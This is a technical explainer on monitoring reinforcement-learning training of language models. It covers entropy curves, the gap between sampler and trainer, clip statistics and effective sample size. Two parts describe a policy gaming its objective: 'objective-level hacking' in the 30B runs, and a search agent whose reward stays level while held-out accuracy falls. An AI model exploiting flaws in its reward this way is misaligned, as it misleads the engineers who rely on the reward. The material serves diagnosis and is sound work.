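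The formula also reproduces the two percentages above. If entropy starts at 0.3 nats and falls to zero, losing 73% of it should produce 76% of the total gain.

Cui and colleagues estimated $a$ and $b$ from the first 36 steps and predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%. The formula takes entropy as input, so forecasting the final score also requires a guess at the final entropy. Zero is the natural guess for a run whose entropy is already falling toward it. For a model of a given size, the constants were the same for every algorithm tested, so switching algorithms would change how fast a run loses entropy but not its final score. The constants also changed smoothly with model size, so a team could in principle estimate a large model's score ceiling from small models.

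A close fit within one run is weaker evidence than it looks, because entropy falls as the score rises, and a curve with two adjustable constants can match many pairs of quantities that change smoothly together. The forecasts and the agreement between algorithms are stronger evidence, but they don't show that losing entropy causes the score to rise. Testing that requires an experiment that changes entropy directly.

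### Why rewarding correct answers lowers entropy

At each position, the policy gives every candidate token $a$ a raw score $z_a$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When the logits change by small amounts $\Delta z_a$, each probability changes by about $\pi(a)$ times the difference between its own $\Delta z_a$ and the average one. Putting this into the entropy formula gives

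$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\big),$$

where the covariance weights each token by its probability. A policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to $\pi(a)A(a)$, the token's probability times its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

A position with two candidate tokens at probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.50 nats. If only the likely token leads to a correct answer, the average reward is 0.8 and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The policy gradient multiplies each advantage by its token's probability, so a step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.16 and −0.16. The likely token's probability rises to 0.85 and the entropy falls to 0.43. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, the signs reverse, the likely token's probability falls to 0.74 and the entropy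 rises to 0.57.

The first kind of update is more common because a pretrained model's likely tokens are usually its better ones. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance during training and found that it was positive most of the time and matched the observed changes in entropy.

Low entropy also slows learning. The derivative of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - \pi(a)$, so the advantage of a token with probability 0.99 is multiplied by only 0.01. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) takes the exponential formula as established and cites a theoretical result that, without entropy control, entropy limits the size of the policy gradient. This would explain why scores level off as entropy approaches zero.

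Clipping can break the simple prediction that rewarding likely responses lowers entropy and rewarding unlikely ones raises it, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found in practice. With a clip range of 0.2, the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability is 1.2. A token at probability 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token at 0.9 never reaches it, because its ratio cannot exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. The upper limit therefore holds back only tokens whose old probability was below 0.83, including the unlikely tokens whose growth raises entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, even with random rewards.

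In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) varied the upper and lower limits one at a time with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Entropy increased during training when they raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, and it fell more than under any other setting when they reduced the lower limit from 0.8 to 0.72. A single setting can therefore make entropy rise in one run and fall in another, even when both use the same data and reward.

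### Runs that improved without losing entropy

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies. KL-Cov puts a KL penalty on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, and Clip-Cov leaves a small share of such tokens out of the update. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page on running both methods, reports that KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did after GRPO's entropy leveled off. With the same $a$ and $b$, the formula predicts a lower score at higher entropy. But the average score on seven test sets rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. So $a$ and $b$ apply to runs without entropy control, and $b - a$ is the ceiling for such a run rather than for the model.

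Jin and colleagues controlled entropy more directly, measuring it on 1,000 training prompts before training and using the result as a target. Whenever entropy fell below the target, the trainer added a bonus for higher entropy and kept increasing it until entropy recovered. After a sharp initial drop, entropy returned to the target and fluctuated around it. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had improved quickly and then stalled as its entropy collapsed.

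They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy averaged over 64 samples per problem. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that accuracy always rises when entropy falls, as the exponential formula implies.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with entropy |
|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 |
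| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 |

Only the programming benchmark comes close to −1, although the models had trained on mathematics alone. An engineer watching entropy in these runs could have guessed the trend in programming scores but would have learned very little about the mathematics scores.

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 13,440 models to lower their own entropy, without any reward. Training on a single unlabeled example for 10 optimization steps improved performance at least as much as reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. Some of the early gain in an ordinary reinforcement learning run may therefore also come from making the model more confident in what it already knew. That would explain a steep early fall in entropy in a healthy run.

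Lower entropy has a drawback that may not show up in accuracy. After GRPO training, Jin and colleagues' model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses, but the gap between the two narrowed, so the model was worse at distinguishing them. An entropy bonus reduced the problem, and a small entropy penalty made it worse.

### A search agent whose entropy collapsed, then exploded

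Entropy can also rise too far. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes five versions of a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The book is one practitioner's account of runs on small models. It was not peer reviewed and reports one run per version.

| Run | Method of controlling entropy | What entropy did |
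|---|---|---|
| v1 | none | fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps |
| v2 | large, constant entropy bonus | exploded, and the text became incoherent |
| v3 | smaller constant bonus | found no stable level |
| v4 | higher upper clip limit | collapsed, but later than in v1 |
| v5 | Clip-Cov and the higher clip limit | settled near 0.73, then declined to about 0.64 by step 750 |

In v1, the responses to each question became more alike as entropy fell. Similar responses get similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. The run did not crash, and according to Verma the reward can look flat but acceptable during such a stall.

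An entropy bonus adds $\alpha H$ to the quantity the optimizer maximizes, where $\alpha$ sets its strength. In v2, the policy could increase the bonus simply by spreading probability over many tokens. Entropy probably also kept rising because, once the text is incoherent, every response fails and all responses in a group get the same reward. The bonus is then the only term left in the gradient, and nothing pushes entropy back down.

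Verma concludes that a constant bonus has no stable setting, because the downward pressure on entropy changes during training. He is less clear about v3. In one table he reports that the collapse returned, but in another he describes a slower explosion with a temporary peak in accuracy.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes two runs with identical settings, including an entropy coefficient of 0.001, in which entropy fell steadily on the original dataset and rose steadily on a new one. The Skywork team switched to a coefficient that adjusts itself, the same approach Jin and colleagues used to hold entropy at their target. An entropy bonus can therefore work if it responds to the measured entropy. Rising entropy in a run with a constant bonus is a reason to read some responses immediately.

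Verma's entropy numbers are hard to interpret without the run's results. Entropy fell by 63% in 250 steps in v1, which failed. It fell more in Cui and colleagues' successful runs, by 73% in 200 steps, while those models were making most of their progress.

The level of entropy doesn't help much either. The v5 run, which Verma considers the healthy one, settled at 0.73, almost four times the entropy at which v1 started. An engineer who had seen only v1 would probably have thought entropy was starting to explode. Verma warns that entropy values from different tasks are not comparable, and these two runs suggest caution even when comparing runs on the same task.

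Clip-Cov may not fully explain v5's results, because v5 also added a reward for good search behavior, given only when the answer was correct. The supposed benefit of v5's slow decline in entropy is also small. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on one set of about 36 questions and by 8.4 points on another of about the same size, which is about two and three more correct answers. Verma's plot of the five runs interpolates between a few logged values, so the endpoints in the table are more reliable than the shapes of the curves.

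A second series of runs in the same book is a clearer case of collapse. A 14-billion-parameter coding agent was rewarded only when its code passed the tests. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps, and its responses shrank to about four tokens. Clip-Cov and a KL penalty prevented a collapse in the next version. The sixth version had healthy entropy and stayed stable up to step 146 but learned nothing, and Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model.

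### What an average over tokens hides

Most tokens in a chain of reasoning are nearly certain, because they finish a word, copy a number or complete a familiar phrase. A few are real choices, such as which method to try next. Suppose 95% of tokens have an entropy of 0.01 nats and 5% have 2 nats. The mean is 0.11 nats. If training halves the entropy of the uncertain 5%, the mean falls to 0.06 nats.

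Two other changes have the same effect on the mean. The response might contain half as many choices, each as uncertain as before. Or the policy might add 100 tokens of predictable filler to a 100-token response without changing any of the choices.

| | Mean entropy | Share of uncertain tokens | Mean entropy of those tokens | Total per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 100 tokens | 0.11 | 5% | 2 | 11 |
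| Choices half as uncertain | 0.06 | 5% | 1 | 6 |
| Half as many choices | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2 | 6 |
| 100 tokens of filler added | 0.06 | 2.5% | 2 | 12 |

An engineer who saw only the first column would see the same partial collapse in all three policies, although the third explores as much as the original. The engineer could distinguish them by logging the share of tokens above a fixed entropy, say 0.5 nats, the mean entropy of those tokens, and the response length. The trainer already has the entropy at every position, so these metrics take almost no extra compute.

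Wang and colleagues argue in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) that a minority of high-entropy tokens accounts for most of the benefit of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Jin and colleagues note that Wang's team improved performance by training on these tokens alone. *PEAR* (2025) describes them as setting the direction of the reasoning. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that guide or connect steps, such as "first", "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy than others, and that the model tended to check its work and correct errors when entropy was high.

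These results are a reason to plot the high-entropy tokens separately, but they don't imply that the entropy of those tokens should stay high. If a policy learns which method suits a problem, entropy at that choice should fall. The fall is harmful if the policy settles on one method for every problem, including those where another works better. Entropy falls in both cases, so the engineer also needs to measure accuracy on different types of problems. Low token entropy suggests that finished answers will be alike too, and pass@k is a more direct test of this.

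### Summed entropies and sampling temperature

TRL's `objective/entropy` sums entropy over the whole response, so longer responses can offset a fall in entropy per token. For example, a 1,000-token response at 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of 300 nats. If entropy falls to 0.15 nats per token while responses grow to 2,000 tokens, the logged total is still 300 nats.

Sampling temperature also affects the logged entropy. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 makes them 0.88 and 0.12. The entropy is 0.50 nats if the trainer computes it from the unscaled logits and 0.37 if it applies the temperature first. If the trainer instead averages unscaled negative log-probabilities over tokens sampled at 0.7, the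 logged value is 0.39. The policy is the same in all three cases. A jump in entropy right after someone changes the sampling temperature or the library version may therefore come from the calculation, and an entropy value from another team's run is hard to interpret unless the temperature is known.

Entropy also depends on the prompts. Jin and colleagues found that it fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others, and that training on less varied data usually produced lower entropy. Yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000. Measuring entropy on a fixed set of prompts would at least remove changes caused by the mix of problems in each batch.

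### Entropy as a predictor of failure

Verma calls entropy "the single most useful diagnostic in RL". His most favorable example is a run with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, whose validation accuracy rose from 1.2% to 29.7% in 20 steps. Entropy dipped and then recovered, and he says this showed that training was working more than fifteen steps before accuracy showed it. His table doesn't support a lead that long. At step 10, entropy was still dipping, but accuracy was already several times its starting value. The table records the recovery in entropy at step 20, after accuracy had jumped.

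*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found no stable link between entropy and the methods' final ranking. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Keeping more entropy did not consistently improve accuracy, and the paper calls average entropy an "ambiguous diagnostic".

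The paper singles out one outright collapse, which happened with Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and never recovered. Over the same period, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share that put a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response failed, so most groups were unanimous. Clip-Cov rarely acted on tokens then, so it could not help the model recover. Response length, the share of well-formed answers and the share of unanimous groups reflect this failure more directly than entropy does.

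The evidence supports using the entropy curve to judge how much of the easy improvement has already happened in a run without entropy control. If entropy has leveled off near zero and the held-out score has leveled off too, more steps with the same settings are unlikely to help much. A steep fall in entropy needs no action while the held-out score is rising. If entropy falls while the score stays flat, the next thing to check is the share of unanimous groups, where the sampled answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong, and which of the two they are. If they are all correct, the problems have become too easy, and the run needs harder data rather than more entropy.

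The training software can also cause part of a fall in entropy. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) corrected the updates of a 30-billion-parameter model for the training–inference discrepancy. With the same data and reward, entropy then declined more slowly and validation scores improved.

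## Ratio statistics and the gap between sampler and trainer in a 30B model

Dong and colleagues slowed the fall in entropy by correcting for the training–inference discrepancy, the gap between the token probabilities that the sampling engine and the trainer compute from the same weights. In their runs this gap grew during training and rose visibly before entropy or the gradient norm looked unusual. If other runs behave the same way, the gap would be a better early warning than either of them.

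### Why two programs disagree about the same weights

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a long sum can affect the total. BF16, a number format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. Inference engines and trainers order their sums differently because they use different GPU routines. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) points out that the engine also generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole response in parallel. Even the same engine can give different results for the same input, because the batch size changes how the GPU divides the work.

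Many engines also sample in a lower precision than the trainer uses. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that with 8-bit sampling and BF16 training, the discrepancy in mixture-of-experts models grows with model size. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) describes an extra source of disagreement in these models. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to different experts, so the sampler and trainer compute the next token's probabilities with different weights.

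The sampler and the trainer usually assign nearly the same probabilities. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them on one sentence that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about a competition problem. Most of the probabilities matched closely, but after "The problem states", the sampler's top choice was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and a line break.

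Rounding in the last step of the calculation probably explains only part of the gap. Dong and colleagues simulated that step in BF16 and in 32-bit precision for 50,000 sampled tokens. The ratio of the two probabilities stayed between 0.98 and 1.02, with a standard deviation of 0.0048. In their real training run, the standard deviation started at 0.014. The comparison is rough because the simulation used random scores and a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens.

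### One number for the gap

The importance ratio $\rho_t$ compares the current policy with the old policy, and a careful trainer computes both probabilities itself. Comparing the current policy with the probabilities the engine actually sampled from brings in a second factor, as the Qwen team's derivation shows:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}(a_t\mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{infer}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{w_t} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\rho_t}.$$

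Dong and colleagues measure the discrepancy at each training step as the standard deviation of $w_t$ over all tokens. Perfect agreement would give zero.

The mean of $w_t$ does not measure the gap, because its expected value is 1 however badly the engine and the trainer disagree. The engine samples the tokens, so the expected value is the sum of $\pi^{\text{infer}} \times \pi^{\text{train}}/\pi^{\text{infer}}$ over the vocabulary. Swift's documentation page *training inference mismatch* gives 1.0 as the ideal mean. A mean that stays away from 1 points to a bookkeeping error. For example, the mean would be below 1 if the engine sampled only from the most likely tokens and recorded their rescaled probabilities, while the trainer computed probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

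Other teams, including the Qwen team, log the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer instead. For small gaps, the KL is about half the square of the ratio's standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.014 corresponds to roughly 0.0001 nats per token. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the KL, so the same growth looks much larger on a KL plot.

### Growth in the 30B runs

The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. At each training step, it wrote 16 responses of up to about 8,000 tokens to each of 128 mathematics problems, and the trainer made four updates on these 2,048 responses. The validation set was the 2024 AIME.

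The standard deviation rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266, the largest ratio in each step also rose, and the correlation between the two programs' probabilities fell. Rounding alone does not explain these changes. The engine received the new weights after every step, so a gap caused only by rounding should have stayed roughly constant.

Dong and colleagues attribute the growth to the objective that the updates optimize. If the engine gives a token a probability of 0.12 and the trainer gives it 0.10, the token is sampled 20% more often than it would be under the trainer's probability, so its advantage counts 20% too much. Over a batch, these errors add to the objective the covariance between each token's contribution and $1/w_t$. The optimizer can then increase the objective without improving the answers, by moving the weights to regions where the engine's and trainer's probabilities differ more.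 They call this objective-level hacking, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the scoring.

They tested the explanation with truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by $w_t$ (0.10/0.12 in the example), up to a cap. The gap grew much more slowly, even though this method changes neither program. That is good evidence that the updates drive much of the growth, although some growth remained.

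A more direct test took a run whose gap was not growing abnormally and deliberately gave the wrong weight to every token that the trainer considered less than 10% likely. Weights of 1.2, 2 and 3 all made the gap grow, and larger weights made it grow faster. Ignoring those tokens also made the gap grow, but random weights with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to the tokens, did not. So a systematic error in the weights is enough to widen the gap. The model's performance also declined permanently in the runs with extra weight on unlikely tokens, but the experiment can't show that the gap caused the decline, since the wrong weights could have harmed the policy and widened the gap separately.

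An appendix repeats four of the settings with a 7B dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Truncated importance sampling again slowed the growth, and wrong weights again produced it. But in the dense model the standard deviation rose only 2%, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, compared with 88% for the 30B model over the same range of steps. Dong and colleagues suggest that inconsistent expert choices leave more room for the gap to grow. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the models also differ in size, origin and training data.

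### A few extreme tokens

A standard deviation near 0.014 suggests that ratios rarely differ from 1 by more than a few percent. If they followed a normal distribution, the largest ratio among eight million tokens (2,048 responses of about 4,000 tokens) would be about 1.07. But in a much smaller model, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found batches in which the largest difference in log-probability was close to 1.0, a factor of about 2.7, while the average difference stayed small.

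A few tokens with large ratios can account for most of the standard deviation. If one token in 10,000 had a ratio of 2.7 and all the others had a ratio of 1, the standard deviation would be 0.017, already above the 30B model's starting value. The rise from 0.0142 to 0.0266 could therefore mean that the gap between sampler and trainer grew across all tokens, or that one additional token in about 5,700 has a ratio of 2.7.

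Logging two more numbers distinguishes these cases. The median of $|w_t - 1|$ rises if the disagreement is general, and the 99.99th percentile rises if the tail has grown. The 99.9th percentile would miss outliers as rare as one token in 5,700. The maximum is even more sensitive, but it tends to increase with the number of tokens in the batch, so it can rise when responses get longer even if the programs agree as well as before.

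The extreme ratios are mostly at unlikely tokens. Dong and colleagues sorted tokens by the probability the trainer gave them and found the widest spread of ratios among the least likely. A drop from 0.02 to 0.01 halves the probability, while a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 barely affects the ratio. verl's optional metric records the difference in probability, which is 0.01 in both cases, so it may barely change as the tail of unlikely tokens grows.

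In the same breakdown, the least likely tokens had an average ratio below 1, and it kept falling during training. A value below 1 is expected even if the programs differ only by random noise, because the engine probably gave the tokens it sampled more probability than the trainer did. The decline over time is more important. Dong and colleagues argue that it reinforces itself, because a larger gap gives unlikely tokens a more distorted weight, which widens the gap further. This would explain why going back to an earlier checkpoint or changing the data did not prevent collapse in their runs.

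### Clip fractions of 0.3% and 15%

Dong and colleagues tested how clipping affects the gap by running GRPO with three upper limits on the importance ratio and comparing it with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). GSPO computes one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, so it clips either the whole response or none of it.

| What is clipped | Allowed range | Clip fraction, step 4 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Growth of the gap |
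|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.8–1.28 | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.13% | slowest of the three |
| Single tokens | 0.8–1.24 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.28% | in between |
| Single tokens | 0.8–1.2 | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.35% | fastest |
| Whole responses | 0.9997–1.0004 | 15.3% | 12.0% | 8.5% | no abnormal growth |

An engineer used to token clipping would probably worry about 15% and ignore 0.35%. In these runs, the gap grew fastest at 0.35%.

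GRPO's clip fraction counts individual tokens, while GSPO's counts whole responses. GSPO's clipping range is at least 500 times narrower on each side, because averaging over thousands of tokens cancels most of the movement in individual ones. If all 1,000 tokens of a response have a ratio of 1.0005, GRPO clips none of them, while GSPO clips the whole response. If one token has a ratio of 1.3 and the other 999 stay at 1, GRPO clips that token, but the geometric mean is only 1.00026, so GSPO does not clip the response. Clip fractions can therefore be compared only between runs that use the same algorithm and clipping range.

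Tighter token clipping limits each update, but it may not make training safer. It also sets the weight of some tokens to zero, and which tokens it affects depends on their probability. An upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio affects only tokens whose old probability was below 0.83. Clipping therefore causes the same kind of distortion as the wrong weights in the injection experiment, and a tighter limit distorts more tokens. GSPO avoids this link between weight and probability by treating every token in a response the same way.

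The evidence for this account of clipping is correlational. It comes from three settings whose results fall in order of clipping range, and from a GSPO run that differs from them in other ways too. Dong and colleagues call the GSPO comparison indirect evidence. The differences at step 4 must come mainly from the clipping limits, because the gap had barely had time to grow. The later increases in the two runs with tighter limits could have caused the growing gap or resulted from it.

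When the Qwen team made two or four updates per batch with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, runs without clipping collapsed early, so the table is not a reason to loosen clipping without limit. The team's clipped runs allowed ratios from 0.8 to 1.27, close to the loosest setting in the table.

### Effective sample size

A clip fraction counts the tokens outside the range but ignores how far outside they are. Effective sample size takes the distance into account. It estimates how much of a weighted batch really contributes to the average, and Swift defines it for weights $w$ as

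$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(w/\mathbb{E}[w])^2\big]}.$$

The effective sample size is 100% when all weights are equal. Suppose a batch has 99 responses with a weight of 1 and one with a weight of 50. The mean weight is 1.49 and the mean squared weight is 25.99, so the effective sample size is $1.49^2/25.99$, or 8.5%. The batch is equivalent to about 8.5 equally weighted responses, because a single response supplies a third of the total weight. The clip fraction is 1%, since only that response is clipped.

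The clip fraction can also be high when the effective sample size is high. If half the weights are 1.25 and half are 0.75, all of them fall outside a clip range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the clip fraction is 100%, but the effective sample size is still 94% of the number of samples.

Capping weights at 5, the Qwen team's limit, raises the effective sample size of the batch with the weight of 50 to 87%. If a library computes effective sample size after truncation, a healthy value may mean only that the cap is working. The clipped fraction next to it shows how often the cap was needed.

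Effective sample size barely changes as the gap grows when it is computed over single tokens. The mean of $w_t$ is 1, so the formula reduces to $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $w_t$. The 30B model's growing gap would lower the effective sample size from 99.98% to 99.93%. When whole responses are corrected, each response's weight is the product of its token weights. If the token errors are independent, the effective sample size for responses of $T$ tokens is $(1+\sigma^2)^{-T}$, which falls exponentially with $T$.

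| Response length | σ = 0.0142 | σ = 0.0266 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 1,000 tokens | 82% | 49% |
| 8,000 tokens | 20% | 0.3% |

These values are only a guide, because real errors within a response may be correlated. But they show why a gap that looks negligible per token can make response-level correction unusable for long reasoning responses.

According to Li and Liu (2025), the gap causes bias, which pushes the policy toward the wrong solution, and variance, which halts training. Effective sample size detects only the variance. In the injection experiment, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.2 did not make the gap grow, although they correspond to an effective sample size of 96%. Raising the weight of unlikely tokens to 1.2 did make the gap grow, although the effective sample size would be 99.8% if those tokens were 5% of the total.

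### Whether the gap moves first

Dong and colleagues say that the gap between sampler and trainer often gives the earliest sign of an impending collapse. Early in the runs with wrong weights, the gap had already risen noticeably while entropy and the gradient norm were not clearly abnormal. By the time the runs collapsed, all three were abnormal. Entropy fell in the ordinary GRPO runs and surged in the runs with extra weight on unlikely tokens, but the gap grew in both, so an alarm set only for falling entropy would have missed some of the failures.

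This is weak evidence that the gap gives early warning in general. The close-up comes from runs where the researchers introduced an error they knew would widen the gap, so it is unsurprising that the gap moved early. They also don't report the lead time in steps. A spontaneous collapse would be a fairer test, and the other studies of such collapses are less encouraging.

In Zhang and colleagues' GRPO-style runs with a dense 4-billion-parameter model, the discrepancy between sampler and trainer began to rise at about step 300, when validation accuracy also collapsed. They measured it by taking the difference between the sampler's and trainer's log-probabilities for each whole response, then averaging the absolute values over the batch. Token errors of opposite sign cancel within a response, so this measure might react later than a standard deviation over tokens. The two studies disagree about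 timing, but they used different measures.

Zhang and colleagues report that the earlier signal was response length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, both in this model and in an 8-billion-parameter one. They also prove an upper bound on the gradient error that is proportional to the square of response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. The actual error can be smaller than the bound, however, and in the PPO experiments at Fudan and ByteDance, length rose early under every method, including those that stayed stable. A jump in length is a reason to watch the gap more closely, but by itself it is weak evidence of collapse.

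Their runs support Dong and colleagues on another point, because the gap stayed small when the learning rate was ten times smaller. That would make little sense if the gap came only from fixed numerical noise. The runs also show that a dense model can collapse in this way, so the tiny growth in Dong and colleagues' dense model doesn't guarantee that other dense models will be stable.

Earlier work showed that the gap between sampler and trainer affects training but did not settle when the gap changes. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed with a dense 32-billion-parameter model that fast sampling effectively trains the policy on another policy's responses, and that correcting for the difference improved results. Their workshop paper, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that truncated importance sampling also stabilized training when the sampling engine used heavily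 reduced precision.

In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) described four GRPO runs with a 14-billion-parameter model that used tools while reasoning. All four failed as their gradient norms suddenly exploded, including runs with a single update per batch. With a single update, the policy can't have drifted from the one that generated the responses, so they suspected the inference engine. They have since revised the post to limit its claims to the runs that support them and to correct several readings of its figures. The original post is stronger evidence that such collapses happen than it is of the order of events within them.

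A small gap does not guarantee a healthy run either. The Qwen team made the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts, which reduced the KL divergence between the two. In runs with one update per batch, this did not improve performance. Without an importance-sampling correction, training still failed rapidly. The team sampled in 8-bit precision to make the test hard, so the remaining gap may have been large by other standards.

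### A collapse that the update KL missed

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the strongest evidence that the gap itself causes collapse. It compares vLLM, a standard inference engine, with VeXact, an engine built for the study whose log-probabilities match the trainer's exactly. Both runs trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes one update per batch and doesn't clip ratios. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation score of 0.534. Only the engine differed between the runs, so the evidence that the gap caused the collapse doesn't depend on showing that the gap widened before the reward fell.

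In a second experiment, with GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the update KL and the gradient norm gave no early warning of the problem. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities itself, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps. The update KL stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps, close to its value in the VeXact run, where the reward stayed around 0.93. The gradient norm spiked only after the reward had started to decline. The reward partly recovered, then dropped again and was near zero after step 1,665.

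The update KL did not reveal the failure because the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, which removes $w_t$ from the importance ratio. The update KL and the clip fraction are both calculated from that ratio, so they can show that each update is small but not whether the engine's probabilities match the trainer's.

When the researchers used the engine's recorded probabilities instead, $w_t$ stayed in the ratio and the update KL rose noticeably. The reward still fell to about 0.4, without a comparable spike in the loss. They think the optimizer was improving the policy as the trainer computes it, and that part of the improvement was lost when the engine ran the same weights. In a separate check over the first 10 steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, compared with none under VeXact.

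Runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model gave the same result. The experiments use mathematics problems almost exclusively, so the size of the effect in coding or tool use is less certain.

### Reading the gap in a new run

Swift has a setting that logs the gap between sampler and trainer without correcting for it, so a team can measure it before deciding whether to change the algorithm.

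No published threshold for the standard deviation separates safe runs from unsafe ones. The dense 7-billion-parameter model started at 0.0106 and the 30B model at 0.0142, and sampling in lower precision raises the value further. A useful baseline is the first few dozen steps of the same run, on the same hardware and software. If the engine version, GPU type or number format changes mid-run, the baseline has to be measured again.

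A slow rise while the held-out score is still improving calls for closer watching. A rise with longer responses or a stalling score is more serious, because several of the collapsed runs showed that combination. For mixture-of-experts models with spiking ratios, Verma recommends first checking the maximum ratio, how evenly the router spreads tokens over the experts, and the load on each expert. Scoring one saved batch of responses with both the sampler and the trainer can then show whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few tokens or spread across all of them.

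## Held-out evaluation of a search agent whose reward stayed level

A close match between sampler and trainer means that the updates improve the policy that wrote the responses, but the reward may still measure the wrong thing. Verma describes a run where this happened. His search agent's training reward held at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy, the share of held-out questions answered in exactly the reference wording, fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This is one practitioner's account of a single run, but it is unusually detailed about what the reward contained.

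### Five components in one reward

With a reward for correct answers alone, the 4-billion-parameter agent had stayed below the published score of a smaller search agent. Verma then trained it on a weighted sum of five terms:

- F1, the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1
- a grounding bonus when the answer's words appear in the passages the agent retrieved
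- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating a query
- a penalty for malformed tool calls

The four reward terms other than F1 counted whether or not the answer was right. If the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong in 43% of cases. When none of the eight shares a word with the reference answer, F1 is zero for all of them, and the advantages come entirely from those four terms. The update then trains the agent to limit its searching and repeat what it finds, but not to answer correctly.

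The total can stay level while this happens, as an example with invented weights shows.

| Component | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Grounding, weight 0.4 | 0.20 (half of answers grounded) | 0.28 (70% grounded) |
| Searches, 0.04 each | −0.08 (two searches) | −0.04 (one search) |
| Repeated queries | −0.02 | 0 |
| Total reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |

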